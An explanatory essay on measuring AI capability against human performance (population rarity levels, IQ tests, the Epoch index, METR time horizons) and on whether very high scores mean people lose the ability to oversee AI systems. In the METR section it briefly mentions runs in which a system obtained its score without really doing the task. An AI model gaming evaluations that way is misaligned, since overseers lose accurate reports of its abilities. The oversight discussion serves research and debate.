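# Extrapolating AI capability scores on human-anchored scales, and what very high scores imply for human oversight

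## Human-anchored scores and the argument built on them

A human-anchored scale measures what an AI system can do in units based on human performance. A raw score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, is hard to interpret on its own. Solving 62% of the problems could be impressive or poor, depending on the problems. The score is more informative if the reader also knows that one person in a thousand could do as well, or that each problem takes an engineer half a day. Researchers and AI companies therefore report many results this way. Forecasters extrapolate these results, and some of them conclude that people will soon be unable to oversee the systems at all. That conclusion depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

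### How people supply the units

The oldest of these scales are based on rarity in the population. A percentile gives the share of people whom a test-taker outscores. IQ tests convert the same ranking into points on an assumed bell curve, with the average set at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. On that curve, about one person in 44 scores 130 or more, and about one in 740 scores 145 or more. A score of 195 corresponds to roughly one person in eight billion, which is about the number of people alive, so there are no people to anchor a higher score.

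Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, adapt scoring by rarity to AI. They give each test question the level −log *p*, where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With logarithms to base 10, questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer lie between levels 0 and 1, questions that 1% to 10% can answer lie between levels 1 and 2, and each further level makes success ten times rarer. A system can then have a different level for each of 18 kinds of capability and knowledge, instead of a single rating of "human level". Because nobody has tested the whole world, they ask language models to estimate the worldwide success rate from smaller samples, such as the results of international school tests.

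Another unit is human working time, with a task counted as harder the longer a skilled person needs for it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses this unit for its time horizon, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark put the horizon at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These are the times a person would need, and the system may finish much sooner. They also depend on which person does the task, since an engineer who knows the code will finish sooner than a newcomer. Romero and colleagues point out that the engineers whose working times underlie such figures are a very particular sample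 of humanity.

Groups of experts can also supply the reference point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, specialists in the relevant field average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues put the leading models in their comparison at 85% to 88%. With only this one reference point, a reader can tell that the models are above the specialthe specialists' average, but very little about how far above. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed more elaborate AI Capability Indicators, which describe levels of performance in nine domains, from language to robotic intelligence, and compare them with human skills. It has published them in beta form because it thinks AI researchers and psychologists are still some way from agreeing.

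The Elo ratings used in chess are a useful comparison. A rating summarizes a player's results against other rated players, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten game points for every one the opponent scores. People anchor this scale only as opponents, so once chess programs play mainly against each other, their ratings can keep rising without human involvement. This hardly matters for chess, because being good at chess and beating people at it are nearly the same thing, but software engineering and scientific reasoning have no agreed game to win.

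### The curve that most of the scales share

Most of these measurements use, or can use, the same small piece of mathematics. The logistic model gives the probability that a test-taker with a certain ability succeeds at a task with a certain difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system with an ability of 2 succeeds half the time on a problem of difficulty 2, because the gap is zero. Its chance is 73% on a problem of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. If its ability rises to 3, the three chances become 73%, 88% and 27%. The gains in percentage points are unequal, but the odds of success grow by the same factor, about 2.7, on all three problems.

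In practice nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates both together from a record of which test-takers solved which items. A problem that only strong systems solve gets a high difficulty, and a system that solves such problems gets a high ability. A computer adjusts all the numbers until the predicted chances fit the record as closely as possible. The zero point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Many versions also give each item a slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

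Elo uses this curve with the opponent's rating as the difficulty, and one unit of ability in the formula equals about 174 Elo points. METR uses it with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model from the research group Epoch AI, treats whole benchmarks as the items. Statisticians call the assumed curve a link function. Romero and colleagues cite some evidence for it from experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which the success rate of AI systems follows a logistic curve as the problems get harder.

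The type of scale determines what a reader may do with the resulting numbers. An ordinal scale gives only the order of its values. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner.

On an interval scale, equal differences between scores represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is the standard example, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30.

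The order of scores is enough to show that one model beats another. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that a system is *far* above people, also depend on the distances between scores, and researchers dispute whether those distances are meaningful for AI capability scores.

### What human oversight involves

Human oversight means that people can judge what an AI system does and act on that judgement. It requires three abilities that are easy to confuse. Understanding is the ability to follow why an output is right and predict what would change it. Checking is the ability to establish whether the output is correct or acceptable, even without that understanding. Correcting is the ability to stop the system, undo what it did, or change how it behaves.

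Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. Mathematics offers an example of how people might supervise such systems by checking work they don't understand. Anthropic has since announced that Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own, over 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. Someone who cannot follow the argument can still run the program and learn that the proof is valid, provided someone has confirmed that the formal statement really is Fermat's theorem.

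People can also keep the power to stop a system they do not understand. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that no description people can fully understand captures how today's models work overall. He also writes that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it needs to. In September, Fortune (2026) reported the company's position that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

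The power to stop may be worth little, though, if the people who hold it cannot tell when to use it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build their own successors, gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after a fairly opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge has full authority to disagree but may never do so. If experienced judges defer to a simple tool in a courtroom they know well, people will presumably find it harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that an even stronger system is safe.

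### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the reasoning from rising scores to the loss of oversight looks like this:

1. Scores on human-anchored scales have risen along a steady line.
2. The line will continue.
3. A score far above the human range means a capability far above the human range.
4. Humans cannot understand or check a system whose capability is that far above their own.

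If all four premises are true, people will lose the ability to judge the work of the leading systems. Premises 1 and 2 are a forecast about scores. Premises 3 and 4 connect scores to oversight, and a person could accept the forecast while rejecting either of them. None of the premises is about stopping or correcting a system, so a full loss of control follows only with the further premise that people who cannot check a system will not know when to stop it or will be unable to stop it.

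The claim of a steady rise requires a stated axis and repeated measurements of successive systems, on tests that stay comparable, with margins of error. The horizons that Anthropic reports curve sharply upwards when plotted in plain minutes. They resemble a line only on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. Even there the rise is uneven, because the horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Anthropic also says that the doubling time fell from roughly seven months to roughly four, so the longer record contains at least one change of slope.

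Past data alone cannot show that a trend will continue. That also requires an explanation of what has driven the trend, reasons to think those drivers will last, and a record of how earlier extrapolations turned out. Anthropic extends its trend to tasks that take a person days in 2026 and weeks in 2027. It says the trend could slow because of diminishing returns from larger models, shortages of chips or electricity, or the possibility that good research judgement does not come from scaling at all. It reports no slowdown so far and thinks a stall unlikely. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns instead that forecasters who extrapolate only from past and present capabilities will underestimate what is coming, since most of the economic gains would come from tasks that AI cannot yet do.

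Inferring very high capability from a very high score requires showing that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity), that distances on the scale still mean something far above the last human reference point, and that high scorers also do better at work outside the test. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify, so a score based on easily measured tasks could rise faster than the system's other abilities. He does not find this reassuring, because he thinks a system can become very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them, and that its capability becomes harder to judge as it surpasses people on more of them.

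Testing the claim that people cannot understand or check such a system requires experiments. Checkers of known ability would judge the work of stronger systems as the gap in ability widens, and the experiments would report understanding and checking separately. In 2022 Anthropic had no system that broadly exceeded people, so its researchers chose tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the model fail. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant substantially outperformed both the assistant alone and their own unaided efforts. This result is encouraging, but it comes from two question-answering tasks with a small gap in ability, while the claim concerns a large gap.

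The arguments about large gaps are mostly from principle, and they conflict. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that our ways of holding authority to account assume limited differences in ability between the parties, and that a radically superior AI authority would fail several of the requirements. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) accepts that today's techniques are opaque but sees no compelling reason why AI must remain so, and proposes systems whose internal structure people could read and modify. How well people can follow a more capable system may also depend on the subject. *Davidmanheim's Shortform* observes that people can mostly follow superhuman chess, but is less sure about Go, where a famous 2016 move by the program AlphaGo may have been beyond expert understanding or may just have been a new style that experts could learn.

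In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) makes much the same argument as the four premises. He points to METR's rising curve, sees no sign of a slowdown, and concludes that humanity's destiny is mostly out of its hands. He grants that intelligence has no single indisputable measure, but thinks this doesn't matter given what the systems can already do. Engineers still check the code that AI writes, and he argues that this will become uneconomical as the code gets better and cheaper, not that engineers will be unable to do it.

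Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as electricity and the internet did, and they object to treating it as a separate species or a humanlike intelligence. They see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Scores could keep rising without contradicting any of these views. They wrote in April 2025, when the horizons in Anthropic's series had reached about an hour and a half, but their claim was a prediction about the foreseeable future as well as a description of AI at the time.

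## Placing an AI system on a scale of human performance

The argument that humans will lose oversight of AI systems as scores rise starts with a number comparing a system's performance with people's, which is harder to measure than it looks.

### From a test question to a level

Romero and colleagues start from questions that many people have already answered, and they know what share of those people got each one right. The questions come from five sources. PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds, and TIMSS tests schoolchildren of about 9 and 13 in mathematics and science. ICAR is a free set of reasoning puzzles. UK Biobank, a British health study, gave 13 short reasoning questions to about 168,000 middle-aged and older adults. ReliabilityBench has 401 questions that 189 residents of Britain and the United States tried.

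Questions can be hard for different reasons, so the next step is to rate what each question demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework for this called ADeLe. It has 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes to read and complete. Each scale has a written rubric with three example questions per level, and a language model applies it. The paper used GPT-4o, which agreed well with a consensus of five human raters (0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good). Those five raters also wrote the paper, so people new to the rubrics might agree less.

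The same ratings can produce a profile of an AI system. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure one ability, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, fitted a logistic curve of success against the level of demand, and took the level at which the system succeeded half the time as its score. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

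The levels are meant to reflect how rare success is among people. For knowledge, they correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues took from education statistics the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, and extended it to all the other scales. The rule doesn't seem to fit all of them. For example, they suggest that the Sally–Anne task may be level 4 for social reasoning. In this task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out that Sally will look where she left it. By the rule, about one person in a thousand would pass, yet most children pass by the time they start school.

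Romero and colleagues therefore try to calibrate the levels against actual people, using a language model to estimate worldwide success rates. For example, 19% of students succeeded on a PISA question that required them to calculate a man's walking speed from a formula and the length of his pace. The language model receives the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, then estimates what percentage of the world's population would succeed under similar conditions, allowing for age, access to education, forgetting and illness.

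Suppose it answers 8%. The level of the question is then

L = −log_B(*p*)

where *p* is the 8% and the base B, which need not be 10, sets how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10 the walking question is at level 1.1, and with B = 3 it is at level 2.3.

The last step is to estimate the base for each scale. The researchers take the questions whose highest demand is on that scale, average their estimated difficulty at each rubric level, and fit a straight line through the averages. They measure difficulty in powers of ten, so a line with slope *m* gives a base of 10^*m*. For knowledge, the slope is 0.71 and the base is about 5, so each additional level makes success about five times rarer, rather than the ten times the original rule assumed. The other bases range from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to about 32 for volume, the scale for how long a question takes.

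These estimates are rough because each line is fitted to at most five averages. For social reasoning, the line slopes the wrong way, so questions with higher ratings appear easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4. In places they also explain the bases by how transformer models process long texts, although they fitted the lines to estimates of human performance.

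### How good the population estimates are

Nobody can check the worldwide estimates directly, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller version of the problem where they already knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as older people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. They used 27 wordings of each prompt.

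The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points for ICAR, 9 to 11 for PISA and 12 to 16 for TIMSS. Using the subgroup's own rate, unadjusted, as the estimate would be off by about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The language models were therefore clearly useful on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five had larger errors than this baseline, and all five were worse than it at ordering the questions by difficulty.

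The TIMSS results also depended heavily on the country. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results in one group of countries, which included the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, but only 0.02 in the other, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues reply that the method gets worse predictably as cultural distance grows, and that this gives us a way to measure cultural distance. That may be true, but the method is meant to estimate how the whole world would do, and most people live outside the countries where it works best.

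The language models also gave different estimates of the world population's success rates. On a small set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual success rates by 9 percentage points on average. For the other four models, the difference was 43 to 45 points. We'd expect some difference, because the world population includes many adults who have forgotten their school mathematics. But all five models were estimating the same population, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

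Better human data would help, because the existing samples are narrow. About three-quarters of the roughly 97,000 people in ICAR's original sample were in the United States, and most were students. The researchers reply that public data with individual answers and detailed demographics are unusual, and that they have tried only a few prompting schemes, so there is room for improvement. They also admit that a world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" easier to reach than it would be for a sample of healthy, educated adults.

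Their more general reply is that the choice of reference population matters little once the scale is fixed, just as it matters little how people first chose the metre's length. This reply works for comparing systems with one another or with particular groups of people, but not for finding what share of humanity could match a system, because that share is itself the language model's guess.

### Where the people run out

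Even perfect estimates would only work up to a rarity of one in the 8.3 billion people alive, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The person at that limit is at level 9.9 if B = 10 (log₁₀ of 8.3 billion) and level 20.8 if B = 3.

With the estimated bases, this point falls in very different places on different scales. The last column below shows the formula's result for the bases that Romero and colleagues report. The fit ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the averages lie exactly on the line.

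| Demand | Estimated base B | Fit (R²) | Level of one person in 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| Attention and scan | 17.19 | 0.86 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.64 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.77 | 14.1 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.17 | 0.98 | 19.8 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 0.12 | 20.9 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 0.57 | 41.2 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 0.43 | 48.6 |
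| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 | 98.8 |

A spatial level of 98.8 is not credible. The base is close to 1, which means that questions with higher ratings were barely harder for people, so the rubric needs harder questions at the top. The table still shows that a level means little unless we know its base.

A steady trend could reach the end of the human range quickly. A system that starts at an IQ of 130 and gains 15 points a year passes 195 in about 4.3 years (65/15). Real data end well below that score. The PISA round tested at most about 450,000 students, so the rarest success it could record is one in 450,000, which is level 5.7 with B = 10, or an IQ of about 169.

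A higher number can still mean something, since a system with an ability of 12 solves half of the questions whose difficulty is 12. But that difficulty can't be found by counting people, so somebody would have to assign it by extending the rubric, continuing the fitted line, or inferring it from which AI systems fail the questions. We could still describe level 12 with B = 10 as "one person in a trillion", but there aren't a trillion people, so the phrase would only describe the far end of a curve fitted to real people.

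Some published scores already involve this kind of extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues' questions stop at level "5 or more", but several of the abilities they report are above 5. To fit their curves, they add an artificial data point at level 20, where no questions exist and they assume a success rate of zero, and they give this point half of the total weight. The highest reported abilities therefore depend partly on that assumption.

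### Human groups on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to anchor a scale with particular kinds of people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does this with the Rosetta Stone, the statistical framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers collected people's scores on the framework's benchmarks and entered each group of people as if it were an AI model. The results are in the framework's units, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54 and GPT-5 scores 2.81.

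| Group | Estimated capability | Date at which the trend of leading models reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly crowd workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (PhD-level specialists) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The order of the groups is sensible, but it is based on very little data. Most groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers have two. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and the top player got 90% on the GeoBench benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the crossing, but this leaves out uncertainty about where the top performers fall on the scale, which must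 be large with only two scores.

Experts of the same kind can get quite different results on the same test. Two groups of PhD-level specialists averaged 70% and 81% on GPQA Diamond. One of the two scores behind the expert committee records how often finance experts agreed with each other, rather than how they did on a test. The other comes from 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists, who worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access and together solved 35% of the FrontierMath problems. People can do more together than alone, so a scale based on the share of individuals who succeed could reach a point where no individual can solve a problem but a team still could.

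The standings are also out of date. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database, but Epoch AI has since scored newer models, such as GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

The main analysis leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks because their designers made them easy for people and hard for machines. One of them, ARC-AGI, consists of abstract puzzles, and others test common sense. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab included these benchmarks, the average human ranked above the PhD-level specialists. The framework estimates difficulty largely from how AI models perform, so a crowd worker gets a lot of credit for answering common-sense questions that models fail. The specialists got no such credit because studies had mostly tested them on hard science.

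The researchers tried to fix this by filling in missing scores, giving generalists and specialists 100% on any benchmark where average people scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, whose score still seems too high. The researchers think the remaining problem is probably missing data too, because nobody has given the hard benchmarks to average people. This is plausible, but they also accept that a single axis is only an approximation, and they are working on a version with several.

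A commenter objected that the claims about crossing human levels can't be true in the ordinary sense, because average people, generalists and experts are all still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that the results are about closed-ended technical questions and don't show that a model can replace an expert at work. But on those questions, real experts with limited time scored lower than the leading models.

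A benchmark that is easy for people and hard for machines may not stay hard for machines. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC-AGI series, counts the actions a player needs to complete each level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But test designers keep looking for new gaps between people and machines. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and small changes (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

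### What a single number hides

A system's abilities can be so uneven that their average is misleading. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that requires those abilities at levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average is 2.25 and the question's is 1.25, so the averages predict success. But the system will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the system is at level 2.

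Real models show this kind of unevenness. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) answered 70% of the ADeLe questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-405B, which is almost 30 times larger, answered 68%. Their scores are close, but across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason step by step, as the DeepSeek model was, did better at logic and mathematics. An employer choosing between the two would need to know whether the job depends more on knowledge or on logic and mathematics.

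Romero and colleagues report that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. Their bases show how calibration could reveal such a difference, since a system at level 4 on both scales would match about one person in 670 on knowledge but only one in nine on quantitative reasoning. They don't report calibrated scores for actual systems, so the size of the difference remains unclear.

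Zhou and colleagues address unevenness by reporting the whole profile, and they have some evidence that this works. They trained a simple program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program identified which was which about 84% of the time. On benchmarks that it hadn't seen in training, this fell to 75%. Guessing from the model's average score would be right 50% of the time, because that score is the same for both questions.

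### IQ tests given to AI systems

IQ scores for AI systems have most of these problems. The website Tracking AI gives models the public Mensa Norway test, which has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images receive the original pictures, and the others receive verbal descriptions (Bug, *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026*, 2026). If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may repeat the question up to ten times. The best score rose from 135 in 2025 to 145 in April 2026.

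A model's IQ score can depend heavily on whether the test uses pictures or words. In the April results listed in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, GPT 5.4 Pro scored 145 with pictures and 73 with words. A score of 73 would put a person in the bottom 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with words, scoring 130, compared with 82 with pictures. These gaps make it hard to assign either model a single IQ.

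Models may also have seen the public questions, or discussions of them, during training, so Tracking AI keeps a second set of questions off the internet. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the unpublished one. That gap would fit with the model having seen the public test, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that GPT 5.5 Pro scored 130 on the unpublished questions and 73 on the public ones, a gap that prior exposure can't explain.

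Newer models also do well on the unpublished questions. Versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on them in July 2026, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the progress. But the models may still have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, while most of the people whose results define an IQ of 100 hadn't had that practice.

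ADeLe's atypicality scale is meant to address the same problem. It rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet, so researchers can check whether a model does worse on unfamiliar questions. The scale doesn't require access to the models' training data, so the ratings are still a language model's estimate of what that data probably included.

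## Measuring capability by how long a task takes a person

Working time is an attractive unit for measuring very capable systems because a task can always be longer, whereas scales based on rarity stop at the best person alive. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. The method requires finding out how long each task takes people, and much of the dispute about the method concerns those times.

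### From tasks to a time horizon

METR begins by building tasks that a computer can score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are single-step tasks that take a person seconds, 157 come from the HCAST collection, and five are long machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench collection.

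METR then pays professionals to do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and records how long they take. When several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives very slow people less influence than an ordinary average does. For two people who need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

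Next, each AI system attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR looks for runs in which the system got its score without really doing the task, and rescores them where necessary.

The last step is to fit the logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that best fit the system's record. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

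The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Suppose two systems both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other 1.2.

| Time a person needs | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
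| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 16% |
| **80% horizon** | **1 hour 11 minutes** | **3 hours 47 minutes** |

Two systems can have the same 50% horizon even though one can handle tasks three times as long as the other at an 80% success rate. The system with the shorter 80% horizon, whose success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, resembles Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

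The slope can also make the 50% horizon fall when a model's results improve. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The real results include a few failures on very easy tasks, which make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

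### What the number does not mean

In a January 2026 note, one of the method's main developers at METR listed ways people misread it. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long a system can work alone. A system also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

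The number also doesn't apply to all work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a system had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a test made up of priced software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, so models should succeed less often on higher-priced jobs, and METR's author still doesn't know why they don't.

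A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed reliably on some tasks of that length and fail reliably on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three tries at each task would solve 87.5% of them. Because GPT-5 always failed on about a third, more tries would not get it much beyond 67%.

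METR says that work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones among them. The formula still gives a 99% horizon of 20 seconds for the system with the shallow curve in the example above, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

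### The people behind the times

METR's baseliners, the people it times, have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. The technology writer Naam cites an estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to about 72 minutes of the specialist's work.

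METR also has no usable timings for 29% of its tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and uses an expert's estimate for these instead. Most of the longer tasks are in this group. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. So a task that an expert puts at eight hours could take two hours, or 32.

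Another difficulty is that METR leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But if somebody gives up after six hours, this is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The public data were not enough to test whether stronger engineers took on the harder tasks. If they did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

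In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks these problems make the chart nearly useless for predicting whether AI will replace knowledge workers. In the first version of the suite, METR used 286 successful human attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. It recruited the engineers who made these attempts mainly through its employees' professional contacts. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from three such people to software engineers as a whole.

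He also objects that METR paid the baseliners $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, but the bonuses he describes weaken this objection. For an engineer paid $80 an hour on a task that takes people two hours on average, success brought an $80 bonus and being the fastest brought another $160, while an extra hour brought only $80. Working slowly would therefore pay mainly for someone with little chance of being the fastest.

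METR's notes address the small sample without naming Witkin. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, from seconds to many hours, so even large errors in individual times have little effect on the estimated rate of growth. This is a good answer for the long-run trend, and ErnestScribbler's results support it, but it is weaker for the horizon of any one system. The January note mentions a warning from Tom Cunningham of METR that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

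Witkin also criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. They rarely penalize a single mistake, they involve no other people or AI agents, and little changes unless the system changes it. METR had listed these differences itself and rated the tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the original 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. We can't infer the horizon on messy tasks from a low success rate unless we also know how long those tasks are. But METR concedes that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

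He adds that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. In the 2026 version of the suite, METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks as public, and most systems' 50% horizons change by only 5% to 10% without them. Opus 4.6 is the exception, falling by nearly five hours, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from a handful of RE-Bench problems, including one that it solved every time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

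### Where longer tasks are not much harder

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They used the same spline for all 26 systems and did not allow it to slope downwards.

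In the more detailed of their two models, each task also has a difficulty of its own:

difficulty = *f*(log₂ *t*) + family effect + task effect

The spline *f* gives the typical difficulty of a task that takes people time *t*. The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all unusually easy or hard, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs. When a system attempted a task several times, all of its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. If runs were independent, as METR assumes, the figure would be about 60%. Eight attempts at one task are therefore much less informative than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

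The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A system therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes, but a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, and they look the same on METR's chart.

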